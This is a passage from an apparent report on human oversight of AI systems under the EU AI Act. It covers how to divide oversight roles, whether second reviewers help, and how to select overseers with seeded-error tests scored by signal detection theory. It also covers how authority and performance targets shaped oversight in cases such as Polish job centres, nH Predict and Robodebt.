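The frontline professional, such as a recruiter or a radiologist, knows the individual case best. A recruiter can replay the recording and hear that the applicant gave a good answer. But a recruiter who handles 30 applicants may see only one or two bad transcripts and assume they are isolated errors. Recruiters also never see applicants whom the tool or a colleague has already removed.

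A senior colleague who reviews a sample of finished cases can compare several people's work and notice, for instance, that one team never overrides the tool. But the review usually comes after the decision, and a sample can easily miss a rare error.

A dedicated monitor watches alerts or a dashboard and has no vacancies to fill or patients to treat, so accepting an output does not save them any work. However, Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at watching passively for long periods. A monitor who has left frontline work may also gradually lose the knowledge needed to tell a strange output from a wrong one.

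Technical staff can see logs, error rates and changes after a software update, but they often cannot see inside the model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) trace what information each party receives when a recruitment tool is built on another company's general-purpose model. The model's developer only has to give the tool's maker high-level documentation, while the fuller technical file goes to the authorities. The human resources department using the tool sees the outputs and the instructions for use. If the underlying model changes, scores may shift without anyone in the department knowing why, so the technician needs a contact at the provider as well as a dashboard.

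A compliance officer knows the legal duties and can bring together complaints, audits and incident reports from across the organisation. But these sources depend on other people noticing a problem, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

An overseer who is close to the work therefore knows its details and can act quickly, but is also under pressure to get the work done. The hiring manager in the template must fill posts quickly, and whenever she ignores a score, she has to assess that applicant herself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychological research traces automation bias partly to the design of the system and partly to motivation, organisation and context, which the deployer controls. A deployer can make the bias worse by choosing an overseer whose targets reward quick acceptance of the system's output.

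Overseers further from the work face less of that pressure and can see patterns more easily, but averages can hide serious errors, and many people may be harmed before a pattern becomes clear. Most sizeable organisations will want someone close to the work and someone at a distance, with a reliable way for each to reach the other. In the air traffic control case, experienced controllers test the AI and collect common errors from their colleagues, and safety engineers turn these complaints into technical specifications. A hospital or welfare agency could use a similar go-between, because a programmer can't act on a complaint as vague as "the tool is odd with older patients".

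The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models must separately allocate risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Deployers of hiring tools have no such duty, but it is sensible for someone other than a risk's owner to also confirm that the risk is under control.

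### Turning roles into posts

The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a multidisciplinary governance structure in its non-binding guide to human oversight. The structure covers everyone involved in the system's life cycle, such as business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. The provider supplies guidance on governance, and the deployer adapts it to its own structure and procedures. For an insulin pump, AESIA wants people who can cover medical treatment, technical operation and risks to patients' health. They also need procedures for following patients' readings, handling alerts and validating doses.

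AESIA's advice is useful for checking that no kind of expertise is missing, but a group with a lawyer, a doctor and a technician can still leave an alert unanswered, a problem the template handles better. An organisation can combine the two by listing the system's risks, naming who monitors, assesses, decides and intervenes in each layer, and then checking that the people named cover the kinds of expertise AESIA lists.

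It makes sense to merge roles into posts only once this is done. In the hiring case, real-time oversight would become part of the hiring manager's job, with another recruiter as deputy. Systemic oversight might take a few hours of a technician's week, or the company could contract it out. The company probably already has a compliance officer, who needs a written duty to respond to reports. The company can give one person several roles, but it should avoid having anyone judge their own work. If the hiring manager also ran the systemic review, she would have to decide whether her own habit of accepting low scores was part of the problem.

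### Review before or after the decision

The posts also depend on when people review the system's decisions. AESIA calls review before a decision takes effect "human-in-the-loop" and review afterwards "human-on-the-loop" (a different sense from the usual one). It leaves the choice to the deployer but usually recommends prior review for high-risk systems, even when there are many cases, because later review may come too late to undo harm to people's rights. In its welfare example, the system proposes an amount of aid for a family and an official validates it before the decision is final. With either kind of review, the system should record its proposal or action and the person's final decision.

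Prior review does not suit every system, including some insulin pumps. In AESIA's example, a doctor validates each dose. But the pumps that Gaube and colleagues describe adjust the background supply of insulin automatically, often while the patient sleeps, and waiting for a doctor would defeat their purpose. The patient oversees these pumps in real time, responding to alarms and switching to manual control if necessary, and clinicians review the data every few months.

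An organisation can also combine prior review with later checks. A welfare agency might require an official to approve every refusal, since a family may be unable to wait for a correction, but check only a sample of grants afterwards. Prior review needs staff whenever cases arrive, and the work grows with the number of cases.

### Whether two reviewers beat one

Organisations that distrust a single overseer often add another. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of two people who each detect 70 per cent of faults. If they work independently, only 9 per cent of faults get past both (0.3 × 0.3), so together they detect 91 per cent.

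That figure assumes that one person's objection is enough. If both must object before anything happens, they act on only 49 per cent of the faults (0.7 × 0.7), though they also raise fewer false alarms. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) works this way, so it protects against false matches but misses more true ones. An organisation should settle what happens when reviewers disagree before it pays for another reviewer.

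Independence is harder to achieve. Two recruiters who read the same garbled transcript will probably both underrate the applicant, however carefully they read. People may also put in less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing.

In older experiments on automation, a second person helped little. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that Skitka and colleagues also published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). In it, 144 students did a simulated flight task, 48 of them alone and 96 in two-person crews. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, while the other instruments were always right. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant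 difference to either. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems and could not press the response buttons themselves, so a crew with a better division of labour might have done better. A parallel study used professional pilots, but none worked alone for comparison.

Experiments in a simulated chemical plant measured effort directly. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 participants three tasks at once, including checking a highly reliable automated process. Participants who shared the checking each did less of it, and pairs made no more checks in total than one person working alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people who shared the monitoring detected 25 per cent fewer automation failures, enough to cancel the advantage of having two people. The advantage returned when participants expected feedback on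 their individual performance.

Cymek's 2024 experiments were more favourable to pairs. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for 36 targets, letter Es hidden in visual noise. They had no other task and no automated help. In one experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector in a supposed team. Team members could not see their partner's results, and Cymek combined the results afterwards. Pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, and people working alone found 40 per cent. Two solo inspectors would have found about 64 per cent between them, so there was no sign of loafing. But the pairs also raised more false alarms (3.0 against 1.6 over the whole experiment) and spent about twice as much time on each image. Cymek did not test whether one person with twice the time would have done as well.

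In the other experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but were not significantly quicker than people working alone (7.6 seconds). The marks were correct for most of the session and then stopped appearing, to simulate a reliable colleague becoming tired. After that, pairs still found 67 per cent of the targets, against 36 per cent for people working alone. A reviewer who sees a colleague's answer can therefore still be useful. Cymek's earlier work suggests more caution when people are busy, since second inspectors with several tasks checked considerably less once they could see a reliable partner's results.

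Evidence from real workplaces on whether a second checker helps is mixed. In the research on mammography that Cymek reviews, some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, one found no difference, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. Nurses and doctors interviewed about double-checking medication described a reduced sense of responsibility, checks skipped under time pressure and deference to senior colleagues. If an organisation pairs a junior caseworker with a manager, the manager should probably not give an opinion first, because the caseworker may defer to it.

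A partner can also make people more careful. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared people learning to program with an AI assistant, either alone or with another person. Those who shared one assistant with a partner felt the most responsible for understanding its suggestions before using them, and those who worked with a partner also used less AI-generated code. Participants could see each other's requests and the answers. The effect seemed weaker when partners hardly talked. Learning to code is very different from deciding benefit claims, but being visible to a colleague may work much like the individual feedback in the control-room experiment.

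Most of these results come from laboratories, where participants know that researchers are watching. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes Linda Onnasch, who worked with Cymek on a study of people checking a robot's work, as warning that motivation tends to fall much more in long, routine shifts with little feedback. The experiments most like AI oversight, in which people checked an automated system, also found the smallest benefit from a second person. The clearest gains came from searching images without automation.

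A deployer that wants two reviewers should therefore have each judge the case before seeing the other's view and, where possible, the system's output. It should also record their findings separately and tell each reviewer how they did. This roughly doubles the work, so it makes most sense for decisions where a missed error would do serious or lasting harm. For other decisions, the same hours may achieve more if the second person looks across many cases for patterns that the first person cannot see.

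## Choosing the people

Once an organisation has divided oversight into roles, it has to decide who can fill them. It needs criteria based on the work itself and a way to check whether candidates meet them. Seniority isn't enough, because a senior recruiter who is excellent at judging applicants may still accept every score a hiring tool gives her. Willingness to question the tool isn't enough either, because a junior colleague who questions it constantly may be wrong most of the time.

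### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power. The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default.
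- Epistemic access. The overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did.
- Self-control. The overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack this, and so may someone whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.
- Fitting intentions. The overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings of people of colour.

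All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Competence, which the AI Act requires, makes these conditions easier to meet but is not a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it.

They also hold that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. So a caseworker who could not have known that a recommendation was wrong is not morally responsible for letting it through, even if she is the overseer on the organisation chart.

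Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not test whether people who meet the conditions catch more errors. Their argument is useful for selection because it separates what candidates bring from what the employer has to supply. Causal power comes almost entirely from the employer. Epistemic access depends partly on the candidate's expertise and partly on what the system displays. Self-control depends on the person, but also on the hours and the monotony of the work. If several overseers in a row fail in the same post, the post itself is probably the cause.

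An overseer's intentions can also conflict when they use the tool themselves. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager must invite only the best applicants, but can correct unfairness in the ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. An employer should therefore consider a candidate's other responsibilities as well as their personal qualities.

### From tasks to selection criteria

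Job analysis is the usual way to set selection criteria. The employer lists the job's tasks, works out what knowledge, skills and attitudes each one requires, and decides which of these a person must have when appointed and which the employer can teach.

Gaube and colleagues help with the middle step by listing what successful oversight depends on. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, relevant skills, awareness of the situation and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible. The employer and the provider determine whether information is available and intervention is feasible, and the employer grants authority. Candidates differ in how well they notice and interpret information and in how willing they are to act.

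For an official who reviews a welfare system's recommendations to refuse benefit, the analysis might look like this:

| Task | What it takes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the recommendation with the claimant's file | Knowledge of benefit rules and experience of unusual households | At selection |
| Notice that a recommendation is wrong | Ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones | At selection, by a test |
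| Interpret the system's scores and warnings | Knowledge of this system and its known weaknesses | Teach |
| Override the system and give reasons | Willingness to disagree, clear writing | At selection; teach the procedure |
| Keep checking after a long run of correct outputs | Conscientiousness and attention | Partly at selection, partly through the design of the job |
| Suspend the system | Authority and knowledge of the procedure | The employer grants the authority and teaches the procedure |

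The last column depends on how long something takes to learn and how much harm the overseer could do in the meantime. Someone who knows benefit law can probably learn the system's screens in a few days, and will have to learn them again after the next update. A software specialist would need much longer to learn how separated parents, seasonal workers and carers live. The agency should therefore select for knowledge of the field and teach the system when filling this post, and do roughly the opposite for the technician who tracks error rates across the agency.

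The right attitudes are harder to identify. Sterz and colleagues expect conscientious people, who are self-disciplined, orderly and inclined to follow plans and social norms, to be better at staying attentive and informed. That seems plausible, but someone who respects rules may also hesitate to contradict a system that management has approved. The welfare agency should look for people who are both conscientious and willing to disagree.

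Every extra requirement also leaves fewer candidates. An agency that wants a benefits lawyer who can also audit machine learning models will take a long time to find one, which is another reason to analyse each role separately. In its checklist, the EDPS asks institutions to keep an up-to-date competency matrix for each function that deals with a critical system, showing what they look for in candidates. The table above is a simple matrix of this kind.

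### How far experience protects

Most of the evidence on who oversees well comes from medicine, where researchers can show clinicians a wrong suggestion and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that the EDPS cites, is still one of the clearest comparisons of people with different amounts of experience. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

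The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Moderate experience gave hardly any protection. Long experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The product was simulated, so the figures show how people respond to what they believe is AI advice and may not match error rates in a hospital.

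Later studies mostly had similar results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had so few readers that one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the results.

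*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) tested medical students and primary care doctors on ear infections. On an index where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards a wrong diagnosis, students scored 1.4, and the score fell steadily to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. A similar index for keeping one's own wrong answer when the AI was right fell from 1.1 to 0.68. The experienced doctors were also better at accepting correct advice, so they were not simply ignoring the AI.

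The kind of experience may matter as much as the number of years. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, found that misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases. The accuracy of advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging held steady. But the early-stage residents put only 44 per cent of malignant cases in the right diagnostic category even when the AI was correct. Part of their trouble was that they could not yet do the task, and people who cannot do a task unaided have little basis for checking an AI system's output.

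An employer should give more weight to long practice in the specific task that the system performs or assists than to general seniority. A recruiter who reads applications every week may well oversee a ranking tool better than a head of HR who last read them ten years ago.

### Where expertise fails

Experts can be misled when an AI system wrongly finds nothing. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the trade publication AuntMinnie, reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. Unlike a false alarm, a false all-clear does not draw an expert's attention to the place where the AI is wrong. This may help explain why the very experienced readers of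 brain scans, who faced false alarms, did so well.

Much also depends on whether the overseer can check the output. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that automation bias grows as independent verification gets harder. A recruiter can compare a stated qualification with the CV in seconds, but she has no quick way to check a prediction that an applicant will leave within a year, even if she has hired many people.

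Experts may also be slow to learn that a system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians, like other people, struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted AI suggestions. This may be because experts judge cause and effect with much the same mental shortcuts as everyone else. For example, people tend to assume that a treatment causes recovery when both are common. An organisation that relies on its veterans to notice a tool's gradual decline could find out too late.

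Finally, experts still need the system's help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of detecting collapsed lungs, found that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases when they used AI. An expert who dismissed the AI on principle would have missed that gain. Good overseers have to recognise when the system is right as well as when it is wrong, and years of service alone do not show whether someone can.

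All these studies are medical, and most were small or used simulated advice. It is an open question whether 11 years in recruitment protects against a bad ranking as 11 years in medicine protects against a bad diagnosis. Experience may protect recruiters less, because doctors often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, while recruiters almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have done.

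### Knowledge of AI, and confidence

Overseers of AI should presumably know about AI, but the usual ways of measuring that knowledge are weak. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only three were based on performance. Most of the others ask people to rate their own ability. Knowledge tests are better, but as Peh and colleagues point out, knowing that AI models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. Peh and colleagues have an interest in making this point, because they are presenting a performance test of their own.

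Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found that a person's ability with AI is distinct from their ability alone. A recruiter who judges applicants well unaided may not judge them well when an AI system shows a score for each one. An employer can test both abilities by giving candidates some cases without the system and others with it. The EDPS recommends periodic tests without the system for people already in post, and the unaided results from selection would provide a baseline for those tests.

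An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an AI system is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it suggested a wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool than without it, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their confidence did not vary with whether the tool was right.

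Doubt does not reliably lead to action. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average, yet accepted half of them. Interviewers will therefore learn little by asking candidates, "Would you challenge the system if you had doubts?" It is better to show them a wrong output.

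### Testing candidates with seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong output placed in a test to see whether the overseer catches it. AESIA recommends what it calls a forced-error mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Its insulin and welfare examples test whether the overseer can correct an error as well as spot it. In the first, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In the second, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official must correct it.

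AESIA wants providers to make this mode available only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. It suggests that deployers use the mode before the system goes live and as a training exercise. The same exercise could easily be used to choose overseers, although AESIA does not propose this. It would be a work-sample test, in which candidates do part of the job. Peh and colleagues note that work samples are among the more valid predictors of job performance, though estimates vary.

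If the provider offers no forced-error mode, an employer can build a simple version from old cases. Experienced staff first agree on the right answer to each case, without seeing the system's output. Someone then puts errors into some of the outputs and removes the personal data, which is especially important if outsiders are applying. The errors should resemble those the system is likely to make, such as undervaluing a foreign degree. They should include both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, because the two are not equally easy to notice. Each candidate should get the same cases and about as much time per case as the job allows.

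It also makes sense to begin with a run of correct outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did. Otherwise the test measures people at their most suspicious. Even so, it only shows what candidates can do when alert, because they know they are being tested. It doesn't show how they will perform on a quiet day in their second year.

Seeded errors can test candidates only where there is a right answer, and some oversight work has none. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether a deployer's overseer in a hiring case would be bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. If people reasonably disagree about whether a ranking is fair, it is hard to defend marking a candidate for the oversight role wrong for disagreeing with the examiner. The employer should seed only clear errors and ask candidates to discuss the contested cases.

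### Scoring the test

Suppose a test has 200 cases, 20 of them with seeded errors. Candidate A catches 16 of the errors and wrongly overrides 18 of the 180 correct outputs. Candidate B catches 18 errors but wrongly overrides 72 correct outputs.

Counting only the errors caught would favour B, who could have caught all 20 by overriding every output. Counting correct decisions is no better, because A gets 178 of 200 right (89 per cent), while someone who accepted every output without reading it would get 180 right (90 per cent).

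Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements of this kind, solves the problem by separating two quantities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains them for an overseer who accepts or rejects recommendations. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem they require before rejecting an output, and a negative c means they reject readily.

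Both come from the hit rate H (the share of errors caught) and the false alarm rate F (the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden). The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. Most spreadsheets can do this with NORM.S.INV. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

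| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 16/20 = 0.80 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| False alarm rate F | 18/180 = 0.10 | 72/180 = 0.40 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.25 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | −0.51 |

On these scores, B is worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and catches more errors only by overriding more often. B catches two more errors but also makes 54 more wrong overrides. That might be acceptable if an override only sends a benefit claim to a colleague for a second look, but not if it replaces a correct insulin dose with a wrong one.

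Sensitivity matters more than criterion for selection because an employer can probably change a person's criterion more easily, for example by telling them to query anything doubtful. The model predicts that if A became as quick to override as B, with false alarms on 40 per cent of correct outputs, A would catch about 97 per cent of errors. If B became as restrained as A, B would catch only about 60 per cent.

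The criterion also depends on the system. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and rates of agreement with the AI do not show whether the interaction's design has shifted people's threshold for accepting evidence. Candidates should therefore take the test on the screens they would use at work. Errors in real use may also be much rarer than one in ten. If a system made 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, A would catch about 8 and wrongly override about 99 correct outputs, so even a good overseer's overrides would mostly be mistaken.

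Override rates of 0 or 100 per cent need a small correction, because z has no finite value there. A common one is to add half a case to each count of overrides and one case to each total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. Because the test contains few errors and many correct outputs, this correction gives a d′ of about 0.8 to a candidate who never overrides anything, so such a candidate should fail regardless of d′.

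### What 20 errors can and cannot show

A test with twenty errors is too small to show whether A or B catches more. A caught 16, which is compatible with a true hit rate of roughly 58 to 92 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval, by Wilson's method). B caught 18, which is compatible with roughly 70 to 97 per cent, so the two ranges largely overlap.

The false alarm rates are much more precise because each is based on 180 cases. They are roughly 6 to 15 per cent for A and 33 to 47 per cent for B, so B clearly overrides more correct outputs. But the gap in sensitivity is about 0.6, with a margin of error of about 1.0 either way, so the employer can't be sure that A is better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. To be reasonably sure of a gap that size, the employer would need at least three times as many cases, which is a lot to ask of an applicant.

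These ranges leave out the uncertainty from the choice of cases. Peh and colleagues describe a long-standing finding that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they get. Testing a candidate on twenty versions of the same mistake would therefore show little about how they handle other mistakes.

A test of this size is best for screening out people who accept nearly everything or override nearly at random. The employer must then choose among the rest on other grounds. To set the pass mark, experienced staff can estimate how likely a barely competent overseer would be to get each case right, a method Peh and colleagues describe for tests in general. Their approach also caps the result after a serious failure. Spotting a dozen trivial errors should not make up for approving a dangerous insulin dose.

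### When the law sets the qualifications

In some fields, employers cannot set their own criteria. German law assigns driverless vehicles a technical supervisor, defined in section 1d of the Road Traffic Act (reproduced by the Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, the state's trade inspectorate) as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. The accompanying ordinance (*AFGBV Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, on the legal site lexmea) has separate sections on requirements for the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and technical supervision. The AI Act, by contrast, regulates overseers only through the duties of providers and deployers.

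Germany's separate regulation on remote driving, in force since December 2025, shows how detailed such rules can be. It covers people who drive a vehicle from a distance, who are not technical supervisors. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, in *Germany: Teleoperated driving*, remote drivers must:

- be at least 21 years old
- have held a driving licence for the relevant class of vehicle for at least three years
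- complete special training in remote control
- meet the same suitability criteria as people who carry passengers
- work for the vehicle's keeper, which rules out external service providers

Rules like these are easy to check, and a company cannot quietly lower them when it is short of staff. But age and years of holding a licence are only indirect measures of ability. Someone who has held a licence for three years may still react wrongly when a video link freezes. The ban on external providers also prevents small operators from sharing a control room run by a contractor. An employer that sets its own criteria could combine a fixed minimum with a performance test.

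### Whether character should count

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that organisations should set criteria for overseers' moral character as well as their competence and knowledge. She reasons that having a human involved does not automatically protect anyone, because people bring their own prejudices and may make a decision worse. She therefore wants overseers to recognise their own biases and act with integrity, prudence, impartiality, sound moral judgement and benevolence. Impact assessments could require detailed job descriptions and periodic assessments of overseers.

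The requirement that overseers have fitting intentions partly supports her view, since a racist admissions overseer may have ample skill and authority but lack those intentions. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) adds that people often expect human oversight to bring empathy into decisions. It describes a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student is caring for siblings, and extends a deadline instead of applying the standard rule. An overseer without empathy might never ask about the student's circumstances.

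These qualities are hard to measure fairly. Candidates know what they should say about integrity, and interviewers may see good character in people who resemble themselves. A vague criterion such as benevolence would give a biased employer an easy excuse to reject someone, in a process meant to protect others from bias. Situational judgement tests, which ask what a candidate would do in a realistic dilemma, are more structured, and Peh and colleagues note that they predict job performance. But a candidate who chooses the right answer on a test may not act that way at work. Using AI to score candidates' personalities would give the employer another high-risk system to oversee.

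Levitina's case is strongest where character shows in conduct. An employer can check for conflicts of interest and for proven misconduct in similar work. It can also test impartiality by adding to the seeded-error test pairs of cases that are identical except for a name suggesting a different sex or ethnic origin. A candidate who repeatedly overrides good scores for one group and accepts them for the other has shown a problem that an interview would be unlikely to reveal. The test needs many pairs, because a single pair proves nothing, and they must be spaced well apart so that candidates do not recognise them.

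A person's character may also change. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of exercises for overseers, based on the idea that people can practise moral judgement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Employers should therefore exclude people for proven past conduct, test impartiality where they can, and not try to rank the remaining candidates by virtue.

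## Authority, independence and incentives

A capable overseer may see that an output is wrong and still let it through because she has no permission to change it, has no workable way to use that permission, or expects to suffer for using it. These obstacles come mainly from the employer, so choosing a better overseer doesn't remove them.

### Permission, controls and consequences

Formal authority includes the power to override an output, suspend the system, or escalate a problem to somebody with more power or knowledge. An override changes the result in one case, while a suspension affects everyone whose cases the system handles. Every overseer needs to be able to override and escalate, but a large agency may want only a few people to be able to suspend a system that handles thousands of claims a day. In its checklist, the EDPS says the task description should state explicitly that the operator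 may override the system. This would make it harder for a manager to treat an override as disobedience.

A right to give advice is weaker than any of these powers. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

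Even someone with full authority needs controls that work in the time available. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were in command of the aircraft, but when an automatic system unexpectedly pushed the nose down, they hesitated or struggled to override it. The EDPS attributes this to inadequate training and limited information about the system, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In an office, the obstacle is usually more mundane. If a case handler can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a two-page form to reject it, the extra work discourages her from using her authority to override.

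Fear of the consequences is harder to see. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because it could later turn out to have been right. This incentive can be strong. Suppose an overseer thinks an output is 60 per cent likely to be wrong, and her managers notice every mistaken override but only one in 20 of the errors she lets through. She has a 40 per cent chance of a reprimand if she overrides the output and a 3 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.05) if she accepts it. She would have to be more than 95 per cent sure the output was wrong before overriding became the safer choice for her.

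When a system rarely errs, most overrides will be mistaken even when the overseers are good, so punishing mistaken overrides punishes good overseers too. Employers should address carelessness or prejudice that shows up over many cases, but not punish honest mistakes in single cases.

For each power, an organisation can check all three conditions:

| Power | Formal authority | Practical access | Freedom from punishment |
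|---|---|---|---|
| Override an output | The task description allows it | Rejecting takes about as little effort as accepting | Honest mistakes do not count in appraisals |
| Suspend the system | A written rule names who may do it and when | Someone can do it whenever the system runs, and staff can work without it | Nobody answers for work delayed by a reasonable stop |
| Escalate a problem | A named person must respond by a deadline | The overseer can reach that person directly | The overseer's manager cannot block or penalise the report |

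### Polish job centres

Poland's public employment service gave its clerks formal authority over an algorithm, but they almost never used that authority. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes the system, which the government introduced in 2014 in job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. The system used 24 pieces of information to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30 per cent of people were placed in the third profile, for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered them little.

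Clerks could refuse the computer's choice, but early statistics indicated that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, most lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The labour ministry had also sent mixed signals, presenting the system as advisory but wanting more uniform decisions.

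Many staff were dissatisfied with the system, even though they rarely overrode it. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The low override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. They had to match people's spoken answers to preset options, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work, so a clerk could perhaps steer the result without recording an override.

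Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied the same system using several research methods. In *How Context Matters*, she argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. She finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped what the clerks did. A course on automation bias would have done little to address these influences.

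The system is no longer in use. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that it breached the constitution because parliament should have defined in law what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019, and GISWatch also gives 2019 as its last year.

### Targets tied to a prediction

An employer can discourage overrides without mentioning them, by rewarding agreement with the system. The insurer UnitedHealth Group had a subsidiary, naviHealth, that managed patients' care after they left hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the American health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3 per cent of the prediction in 2022, and had tightened the target to 1 per cent in 2023, which is less than five hours on a predicted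 stay of 20 days.

A case manager with such a target may have full authority to recommend a longer stay, but each time she does, her own results get worse. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage. Even if that is right, the target gave case managers a reason to treat the tool as more than a guide.

Patients' families sued in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed them to continue with those for breach of contract and good faith. The judge did not decide whether the insurer had wrongly refused care.

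Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review.

The EDPS recommends tracking performance indicators, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reporting them regularly to management. These figures are useful for finding problems, but the cases above suggest that once a manager sets a target override rate, overseers have a reason to meet it whether or not the decisions they review warrant it.

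### Who takes the blame

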